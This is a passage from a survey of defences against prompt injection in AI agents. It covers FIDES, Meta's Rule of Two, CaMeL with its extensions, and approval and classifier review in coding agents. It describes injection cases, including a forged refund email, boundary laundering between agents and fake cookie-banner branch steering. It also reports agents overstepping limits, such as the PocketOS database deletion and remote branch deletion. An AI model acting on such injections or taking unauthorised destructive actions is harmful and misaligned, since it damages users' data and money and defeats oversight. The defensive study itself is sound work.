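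A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is therefore untrusted. SEAgent labels tools, but FIDES can label each field that a tool returns. A mail tool could mark the sender's address as T if the mail server has authenticated it, and the body of the same message as U.

The agent's context also has a label, the join of the labels of every message in it. Since it is hard to tell which passages influenced a model's output, FIDES gives the output the label of the entire context. As under the low-water-mark rule, once an untrusted email enters the context, every later tool call is untrusted as well.

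Before each consequential tool call, the enforcement point checks the labels. Let ℓ₀ be the label of the decision to call the tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the labels of its arguments. The basic policy allows the call only if

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T.

FIDES also tracks confidentiality by labeling each piece of data with the set of people allowed to read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read text derived from both. A policy can then allow an outgoing message only if every recipient may read its contents. This limits what an attacker can learn through an injection, though it doesn't prevent the injection itself.

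With these rules alone, an agent could do little after opening its first email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the model only their names. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the latest three emails to a colleague on Slack. The model calls the messaging tool with the name of the variable that holds the emails, and ordinary code inserts their text. The model chose the tool and the recipient without reading any untrusted text, so both are labeled T. The message itself is labeled U, which a policy for messages can allow.

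When a task requires information from inside a variable, FIDES can pass the variable to a second, isolated model that has no tools. An injection might corrupt this model's answer, but it cannot make the model act. The answer goes into another variable, and the agent can restrict the answer's form in advance, for example to yes or no, or to one item from a list. The label records this form as well as the source. An operator may decide that an untrusted yes-or-no answer can influence a consequential action, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. The agent can also open a variable and read the full text, but this makes the agent's context untrusted.

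### Labels in the forged refund

A fraudster emailed the online shop in a customer's name to say that a lamp had arrived broken, and the $40 refund passed every role check. Suppose the clerk's request names order 5512, and the email also asks the shop to send the money to a new bank account. FIDES updates the labels as follows.

| Step | Label of the new data | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
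| Clerk asks the agent to deal with the complaint about order 5512 | T | T |
| Agent reads the order record: one lamp, $40, paid by card | T | T |
| Agent fetches the email, and FIDES stores the body in a variable | U | T |
| Isolated model answers whether the email reports damage, and FIDES stores the answer | U, yes/no | T |
| Agent opens the answer, which is "yes" | U, yes/no | U, yes/no |
| Agent requests a $40 refund to the original card | U, yes/no | Unchanged if the policy refuses |

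The basic policy refuses the refund because an untrusted answer influenced it. Like SEAgent, it would also refuse an honest customer's refund. If the shop accepts untrusted yes-or-no answers, the refund goes through, because one false answer is enough to get it approved. Limiting the answer to yes or no does keep the fraudster from choosing the amount or the account. The money goes to the real customer's card, so the shop loses $40 and the fraudster gains nothing.

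The outcome is worse if the clerk asks the agent to refund the order "to the account given in the email". The isolated model extracts the account number into a variable, and the agent passes the variable to the refund tool without reading it. The decision to refund is T, because it came from the clerk, but the account number is U. The basic policy refuses this call, but the version that Costa and colleagues tested for sending money checks only the label of the decision, so it would allow the payment to the fraudster. An operator who adopts FIDES should therefore require trusted values for any argument that determines who receives money or access.

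### Security and lost work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. They counted 152 successful injections against an unprotected agent. FIDES reduced this to 21 with its policies switched off and to zero with them on. The 21 succeeded because, without the policies, the model could still open variables and act on their contents.

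AgentDojo counted three attacks on FIDES as successful even with the policies on. Costa and colleagues excluded these after a manual review, which found, for example, that AgentDojo sometimes counts calls that the policy blocked. They also do not count attacks that change only the wording of a reply, such as by planting a hotel recommendation. They do not claim that FIDES prevents these attacks, but a user may still act on the recommendation.

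The zero follows from the design as long as the labels and policies are right. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack targets. A company can't do this for future attacks because it doesn't know which fields they will target. If it wrongly labels a field T, an injection there would pass the check.

The agents completed fewer tasks with protection. The following results are for OpenAI's o1 without attacks. The last column gives the share of tasks an agent can complete with the same sequence of actions, whatever the untrusted data contains.

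| Tasks | Unprotected agent | Label checks without variables | FIDES | Tasks with a fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% | 95.0% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Across all 97 tasks, the completion rate fell from about 81% to 62%. Variables let the agent complete many of the tasks that label checks alone would have prevented, except in travel, where many of the tools could run in an untrusted context anyway. A better model also raises the completion rate. With GPT-4o, which sometimes confused variable names or called unnecessary tools, FIDES completed only 41% of the travel tasks.

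In banking and Slack, the share of tasks FIDES completed with o1 was already close to the share that have a fixed sequence, so a better model would probably gain little there. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. This is right if the bill is forged, but it also stops users from paying real bills. Any system that allows actions only on trusted data will have this problem unless it adds an endorsement or weakens the policy. The tests did not include the restricted outputs, so they do not show how many more tasks the agent could complete under a policy that accepts yes-or-no answers.

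One banking task shows that trusted data can still lead to a poor decision. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see amounts and dates, but it never opened the variables containing the descriptions, which would have shown what the payments were for. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. The change broke no policy, and AgentDojo counted it as a success.

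### Counting approvals as well as tasks

The lost work looks less serious in a later evaluation, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues object that earlier tests compared FIDES with an agent that could do anything without asking. Real products often ask a person before consequential actions, so the researchers counted how many approvals each agent would need for the tasks it completed.

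With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals. FIDES, which asked only when a call failed the policy check, needed about 19 and completed a similar share of tasks. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent could complete 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES 50.1%. Six of the eight researchers who ran this evaluation had also worked on FIDES, so it is not independent. No real users took part, and the counts assume that people approve legitimate actions and stop hostile ones.

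Kolluri and colleagues also built an extension called Prudentia, which gives the model information about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. This raised the share of tasks completed without approvals to 59.1%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data instead of approving each action. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. Once the user endorses the email, its label changes to T and the agent can complete all ten without asking again. However, a mistake can then do more harm. If one item is to send the company's invoices to a stranger, a user who skims the list authorises that too. Kolluri and colleagues rejected the equivalent shortcut for confidential data because the decision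 to release it depends too much on the situation. The same objection seems to apply to endorsing an entire email for any later action.

On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that browse copies of GitLab and Reddit, injections diverted the unprotected agents in 14.6 to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The conditions were favourable, because the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent could do either without reading hostile text. Still, the test shows that labels can work for an agent that clicks and types, because the check depends only on whether untrusted text influenced the decision to click, not on what the click will do.

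### Four kinds of verification

FIDES depends on people or code to assign the labels correctly. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document from U to T after a classifier finds no injection in it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantees. Adaptive attacks have defeated input filters of this kind, so passing one is weak verification. Operators have four better options, but each can also let a harmful input through.

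*Authenticated source.* A mail server can confirm that a message came from the domain in the sender's address. This catches a fraudster who forges the address, but not a real customer who lies or a fraudster who has taken over the customer's mailbox. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions its holder is authorised to take. For example, the person who published the unauthorised Cline release used a genuine token.

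Code can check that an output has a valid format, such as a number for an amount or a yes or no for an answer. FIDES's restricted outputs use this kind of check, which keeps out text that could carry an instruction. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks an agent to book a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4, and the isolated model returns "true". If the hotel's owner had planted the ratings, the answer would still have a valid format, but the user would end up with a bad hotel.

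*Agreement with an independent record.* *Commercial Security* explains that Clark and Wilson treat a company's data as a model of something real, so staff can check a stock list by counting the goods. The shop can also compare a complaint with its order and delivery records, which can confirm that the customer paid $40 for a lamp and that it arrived. But neither record shows the lamp's condition, so a customer whose lamp is in perfect condition also passes. The person who supplied the data must also have no control over the record. At Cline, a matching cache key proved little because whoever stored the files also chose the key.

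*Human endorsement.* A clerk can assess evidence that the shop's code can't, such as a photo of the broken lamp, but a convincing forgery can fool the clerk too. An email, like a GitHub comment, can also contain text that the model reads but a person doesn't see, so a clerk who endorses a complaint about a lamp may endorse a hidden instruction with it.

Combining these checks gives better protection. Once the $40 refund has passed the shop's checks on the customer, the amount and the card, code can endorse the claim for that refund only. The agent still could not use the claim to change the customer's address or delete the account, even if the same email asked for it. A dishonest customer could still get $40 back for an intact lamp, but a shop may accept that loss if it limits the number of claims per customer. None of these checks on an incoming email seems adequate for deleting a production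 database. That request should come from an authorised administrator through a separate channel.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Labelling the data and writing a policy for each tool takes considerable work. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a coarser test that developers can apply while planning an agent. It asks which of three properties the agent has:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
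- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously and should require a person's approval or another reliable means of validation.

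Meta describes how hypothetical agents could comply. A research assistant that browses the open web has A and C, so it runs in a sandboxed browser without the user's logged-in sessions. A coding agent that changes production systems has B and C, so it reads only material from approved authors. An agent can also change its pair of properties during a session if this prevents hostile input from leading to harm. For example, it might browse the web, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

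An agent with only properties B and C satisfies the principle behind FIDES for the whole session, because no untrusted data enters its context. FIDES applies that principle to each call instead. The shop's support agent reads strangers' email, accesses customer records and issues refunds, so it has all three properties, and Meta's rule requires approval or other validation for every refund. FIDES would allow a refund influenced only by the clerk's request and the order record.

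Evoke Security (2025), a security company, says the rule is a good starting point but not enough. It objects that human confirmation shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". The same objection applies to FIDES wherever it relies on people to approve calls or endorse data.

A diagram described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every combination of two properties "Safe", which is too strong. Cline's triage agent might have seemed to have only properties A and C if judged by its direct access. As with the lethal trifecta, developers have to consider an agent's effective privilege, which is much harder than checking three properties.

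Meta is more cautious in its text than in the diagram. It acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, that users may confirm warnings blindly, and that the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. The PocketOS deletion illustrates the first limitation, since the agent destroyed the database without hostile input. Meta's Instagram support assistant, announced a few weeks after the rule, had all three properties but lacked the validation that the rule requires, because the ownership check was broken.

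## Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data: CaMeL

With FIDES, the model chooses each action after the previous one returns its result. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that makes the model write the whole plan as a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. Injected text therefore cannot add an action to the plan, although it can still corrupt the data that the planned actions use.

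### Two models and an interpreter

The basic arrangement comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed a privileged model that takes the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software called the controller passes data between them in variables, and the privileged model sees only the variables' names. FIDES uses the same arrangement.

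Willison himself called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also persuade the user to paste hostile text into a request, and the privileged model would trust it.

Debenedetti and colleagues found another flaw, which Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. An instruction hidden in untrusted text can make the quarantined model return a false value, such as an attacker's email address. The privileged model then sends a document to the wrong person, even though it chose the right actions.

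The dual-model pattern protects an agent's control flow (which tools run, in what order and under what conditions) but not its data flow (the values that pass from one step to the next). CaMeL protects the two separately. For control flow, the privileged model writes a program in a restricted version of Python, a language that models already write well. For data flow, an interpreter (the ordinary code that runs the program) attaches a record called a capability to every value, listing where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call based on its arguments and their capabilities.

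### A false address in Bob's note

Suppose a user writes "send the report to the address in Bob's note". The privileged model sees this sentence and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program like this one:

```
note    = read_note("Bob")
address = extract("address for the report", note, EmailAddress)
report  = read_file("report")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

The `extract` function calls the quarantined model, whose answer must have the form of an email address. Suppose an attacker has added instructions to the note to delete every file and to send the report to mallory@example.net.

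The first instruction has no effect. The program contains no deletion, the interpreter runs only what the program contains, and the model that reads the note has no tools. The second instruction can work, because the attacker's address has a valid form and the quarantined model may return it. The values in the program then have these records:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
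| `note` | Bob's note | The user, Bob |
| `address` | Bob's note, by way of the quarantined model | The user, Bob |
| `report` | The user's files | The user, Bob, the finance team |

An operator could write the following policy for sending an attachment d to a recipient r:

allow(send d to r) if and only if every source of r is trusted, or r ∈ readers(d).

The attacker's address fails both conditions. It came from a note that other people can edit, and its owner is not a permitted reader of the report. The interpreter therefore blocks the email or asks the user to confirm it.

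Even if nobody had tampered with the note, Bob's real address would fail the first condition because the note is untrusted, but it would pass the second because Bob is allowed to read the report. A policy with only the first condition would block this legitimate email, just as SEAgent and FIDES blocked the legitimate refund. The list of readers helps because the attacker cannot change it by editing the note. An injection could still redirect the report to someone in the finance team, but that person could have opened it anyway.

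### The cost on AgentDojo

In CaMeL's published 2025 results with GPT-4o, agents completed 53.6% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and no injection succeeded. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare these figures with their own run of GPT-4o without a defence, which completed 83.0% of the tasks and followed 57.7% of the injections. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so the comparison combines two test setups. CaMeL also used a median of 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

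CaMeL's disadvantage in completed tasks disappears under attack. When the tools' results contained injections, CaMeL completed 54.5% of the tasks and the unprotected agent completed 50.0%.

A simpler defence did better on the same benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a second model to remove suspicious text from each tool result. No attack succeeded, and the agent completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks. But they concluded that the benchmark's attacks are weak. The filter caught a particular set of injections, and an attacker can write others. CaMeL's protection against added steps does not depend on recognising an injection. AgentDojo is therefore better for measuring how much CaMeL reduces task completion than for measuring its security advantage over a filter.

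In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) reran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 tasks without attacks. It completed 49. In at least 22 others, the program did not do what the user had asked. A better planning model could reduce these failures. In at least 17, CaMeL's policies blocked the program. Twelve of these 17 were banking or Slack tasks, and none were travel tasks.

Policies therefore cause much of the drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching them on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. A developer can avoid this loss by leaving the policies off, but then nothing checks the address from Bob's note.

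*SecureClaw* (2026) reports the lowest result for CaMeL, which completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks and let through none of 629 attacks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 tasks. The comparison required adapting CaMeL's released code to the paper's test setup, which may explain part of the difference.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents carry out together. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

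Stronger models may also need CaMeL's protection less often. In a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 injected tasks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show the model is immune, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested.

### When one agent instructs another

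CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which is a problem when the user is another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. An orchestrator takes the request, a database agent retrieves records, and a notification agent sends emails and Slack messages. They asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

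The first two agents kept the database text in variables, so their plans did not change. But the orchestrator inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent's planner read the injected instruction and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the data to the attacker. Each agent had followed a plan based on input it treated as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering", because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next.

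Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planner reads, and variables, which the planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the applicant example, the orchestrator would have to write "send the attached summary to Julie on Slack" and pass the summary as a variable.

In the divided version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, the extra restriction lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The design assumes that each agent receives instructions from a single parent, and does not yet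 cover agents that communicate as peers or write to a shared memory.

### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that clicks and types usually looks at the screen before every action, but CaMeL's planner never sees the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner instead anticipates what the screen might show and writes a program with branches for those possibilities. When the program runs, a quarantined model describes the screen and then checks a condition, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The interpreter uses the answer to select one of the prewritten branches.

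These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for AgentDojo, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

Foerster and colleagues tested the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. They report that it retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, a result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the share was 28%. A user could rarely rely on the higher figure, because someone would have to recognise the successful attempt and undo the failed ones' changes.

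The method used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES completed a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many, because it resent the full history to the planner at every step. Writing the plan once therefore uses far fewer tokens when a task has many small steps.

Foerster and colleagues also found a way to cause harm without adding anything to the plan. Programs for web browsing routinely include a step that finds and dismisses a cookie banner. An attacker can draw a fake banner inside an advertisement, so that the quarantined model returns the fake banner's position and the agent clicks through to the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because false information makes the agent take a branch that the program already allows.

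A policy can't easily stop such a click because the interpreter receives only a screen position. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and having a second model check the first. The comparison caught some static advertisements but missed others whose code also imitated a cookie banner. The second model could not reliably catch fake banners without also rejecting legitimate clicks. They also misled the quarantined model, despite both checks, by altering an advertisement's pixels.

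Branch steering also affects agents that use named tools. If the online shop's program refunds an order whenever the email reports damage, the forged complaint about the lamp still leads to a refund.

### Checking the whole plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, but some rules concern the order of several calls. For example, a company may require its incident team's approval before any computer is disconnected from the network. A complete program allows such a rule to be checked before the agent acts.

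CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, translates the program into a finite set of states. Software called a model checker then searches all paths through those states for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes the path to the planner, which can rewrite the program. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT on seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent. It caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the result shows what the extension is for more than how much better it performs.

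In one test of CaMeLoT that involved no hostile text, a user said that a computer might be compromised and asked the agent to skip the approval to save time. The request was trusted, so a check on where the instructions came from would have found nothing wrong. The planner wrote a program that skipped the required steps, and CaMeLoT rejected it before it could run.

Checking in advance has limits. CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo's tools. The other six depend on facts known only while the program runs, such as who currently has access to a shared file. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops in a way that can make it reject safe plans, so it supplements the interpreter's checks rather than replacing them.

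### Where a fixed plan falls short

CaMeL works poorly on tasks in which the agent has to read something to find out what to do next. It can handle "pay the bill in this file", because the planner can write the payment step before the amount is known. But the planner can't write a program for "do what Alice's to-do email says", because the email could contain any request. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the tasks lost under CaMeL failed because the agent had committed to a plan too early. In some runs, a sub-agent returned data for the wrong machine or period, and the program continued as if the data were right.

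Foerster and colleagues, who include two of CaMeL's original researchers, reply that many tasks depend less on what the agent reads than they appear to. A planner can prepare for common situations, and better models do so more thoroughly. This is convincing for cookie banners, which look much the same on every website, but it does not help with Alice's email. The agent could re-plan after reading the email, which Del Rosario and colleagues regard as the natural remedy for a wrong plan, but if the planner sees the email, an injection in it can influence the new plan. The user would then have to approve the new steps, as with an expansion in Progent.

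A fixed plan can also prevent harm that involves no attacker. The agent at PocketOS ran into a credential problem during a routine job and improvised a deletion. A program written before the job began would probably not have contained that deletion, so the job would have stopped with an error. The system loses this protection if it responds to errors by letting the planner write a new program with access to the same tools.

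The interpreter has to track data correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it does not. It updates a variable's record only when an assignment to that variable runs. In the following program, `balance` is secret:

```
low  = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "hello")
```

If the balance is above 10,000, the interpreter marks `low` as secret but skips the assignment to `rich`, so `rich` stays marked as public. The policy then allows the email. If the balance is lower, no email goes out, so the outsider can learn whether the balance is above 10,000. The planner writes the program without reading untrusted text, so an injection cannot insert these lines, but a planner could produce a similar pattern by accident.

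Garby and colleagues found a second leak in the loop that retries a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on secret data, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. CaMeL's developers had acknowledged that they had no formal proof of its security and called proving it a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved its tracking rules correct with a proof-checking program. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off.

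Even with a correct interpreter, someone has to write the policies. AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces needed 28 policies for tools that change something and labels for the results of 46 other functions. A company would have to write its own and revise them whenever its tools changed. Peters-Gill et al. and Foerster et al. both ran CaMeL without policies, so their measurements don't include this work.

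Debenedetti and colleagues accept this criticism. In a passage Willison quotes, they write that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved" and that users have to specify and maintain the policies. They also acknowledge that frequent requests for confirmation can wear users down. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still struggles with AWS's permission system, and hopes that developers will supply good default policies. Defaults could cover common cases, such as sending a report to people who can already open it. For an unfamiliar recipient, CaMeL still has to block the email or ask the user.

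## Approval of high-impact actions in coding agents

CaMeL and Progent ask the user when their rules don't determine whether an action should run. Coding agents can ask far more often. In its manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code stops for approval before most commands and file changes, and Kiro also asks for approval by default. Approval is one way to verify an action just before it runs. It can catch a mistake that every role allows, but only if the approver would refuse a bad request.

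### What makes an approval informative

An approval is good evidence for an action if the approver has the authority to permit it and sees the exact action, its target and the credential it will use. The approver must also be someone other than the requester, as in separation of duty.

Suppose Dana, the online shop's engineer, asks a coding agent to free up disk space in staging. The agent asks her to approve deleting a storage volume. Dana holds the administrator role, but because the agent chose the volume, her decision depends on what the approval prompt shows.

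| | Vague prompt | Precise prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Run a clean-up command" | Delete a volume and its backups permanently |
| Target | Not shown | The orders database in production, last changed two minutes ago |
| Credential | Not shown | Dana's account token, created for managing domains |
| Dana's likely decision | Approve | Refuse |

Dana asked for a clean-up, so she has no reason to refuse the vague prompt, but the precise one shows her that the agent has picked the wrong environment.

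The agent cannot be trusted to write the precise version of the prompt. The PocketOS agent said it had guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, so its description would probably have repeated the error. The enforcement point has to look up the volume in the hosting company's records. Once Dana approves, the enforcement point must run exactly the call she saw, and only once. Even a precise prompt may not show harm that comes from combining several actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and their cumulative consequences.

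It can also be unclear who is answering an approval prompt. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) describes tools that relay Claude Code's prompts to a phone, a web page or a chat. With Anthropic's own relay, whoever controls the user's claude.ai account can reply. A reply can also change the standing rules. For example, if someone chooses "always allow", later commands of that kind run without a prompt.

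Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. They also want tools to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Dana might refuse to let the agent delete this volume but allow it to delete another, or she might want it to stop deleting volumes altogether.

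### Approval by habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but comparing this with the approval rate proves little, because users may reject a plan when they prefer another approach.

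A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

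Bayes' rule shows how little such an approval is worth:

odds of harm after approval = odds before × P(approve | harmful) / P(approve | harmless).

If the testers approved every harmless command, they were 0.864 times as likely to approve a dangerous command as a harmless one. One tester's approval would then lower a command's chance of being dangerous only from 1% to 0.87%.

Developers may be more careful with their own code, since they would suffer the damage. Anthropic also has an interest in a result that supports its product. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment where participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. When they judged actions one at a time, they approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw in prompts (40.3%). They may have done better than Anthropic's testers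 because supervision was their main task and the session was short. Even so, a check that lets through two in five overreaching actions is weak protection for a production database.

Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code do not seem much less likely to approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected line-by-line changes less often approved destructive commands without close review. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people judge better when they have something concrete to check.

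### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with automated review. By Anthropic's March account, Claude Code sorts each action as follows:

1. File reads, searches and anything that the user's narrow rules allow run immediately. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
2. Edits to files inside the project directory also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control.
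3. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to a classifier, here a second model that decides whether the action may run.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which could mislead the classifier, and the tools' results, which could contain an injection. The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the same material again with step-by-step reasoning. After a refusal, the agent has to look for a safer route. The system brings in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

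In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches from the remote repository. Anthropic writes that auto mode would block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. Auto mode should also stop an agent that responds to an error by searching configuration files for another credential, which is roughly how the PocketOS deletion began.

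In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real tool calls from the company's employees' sessions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, which were actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to have the branch's history overwritten.

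At a 17% miss rate, about 170 of 1,000 overreaching actions would run. That estimate is based on only 52 cases, so the true number could plausibly be from about 90 to 300. The quick first decision alone would have missed 66 of the 1,000, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, about 21 times as many as the full process. Anthropic chose the full process, accepting more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions.

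### Comparable figures

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, in which a separate agent reviews requests to act outside Codex's sandbox. This changes who answers a request but leaves the sandbox's limits in place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven, and the agent stopped to ask a person three times. In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach.

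An outside test of Claude Code's auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), had a much worse result. It used 128 infrastructure tasks written to leave the target, the possible damage or the risk unclear. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because the classifier never reviewed edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. When the expected command was missing, agents edited files to get the same effect. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

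| Reviewer | Test | Misses per 1,000 bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real overreach at Anthropic | About 170 |
| Auto mode | Dangerous commands from Anthropic's tester study | 110 |
| Auto mode | Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks | 810 |
| Auto-review | OpenAI's synthetic overreach | 97 |
| Paid testers | Dangerous commands from Anthropic's tester study | 864 |

Only the two rows from the tester study compare reviewers on the same commands. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Their test is a reason for caution with requests like "clean up old branches", where the classifier must infer how much the user meant to permit. The test predates the changes Anthropic announced in August, which include showing the classifier whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

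### People and classifiers as reviewers

A person can catch errors that no rule covers. Dana may know that the accountants still use a volume labelled "old", or that the database should stay untouched because a sale starts tomorrow. Neither fact appears in a permission or in the agent's context. But she has to stop her own work to review each request, and developers avoid doing that when they can. In Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. Without a classifier, those users would realistically have no review.

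A classifier can review many commands without fatigue, and in Anthropic's study its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. However, its decisions are probabilistic. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and do not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. The reviewing model may also make the same mistakes as the agent, for example if neither model has information about which environment a volume belongs to.

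Anthropic's study gives a rough indication of whether people would catch the dangerous commands that auto mode misses. Auto mode blocked 937 dangerous commands and allowed 116. The testers refused only six of the 116 (5%), so adding them as a second check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. They refused 137 of the 937 that auto mode blocked (15%), so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people to spot too. A careful reviewer with more information might catch many more, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

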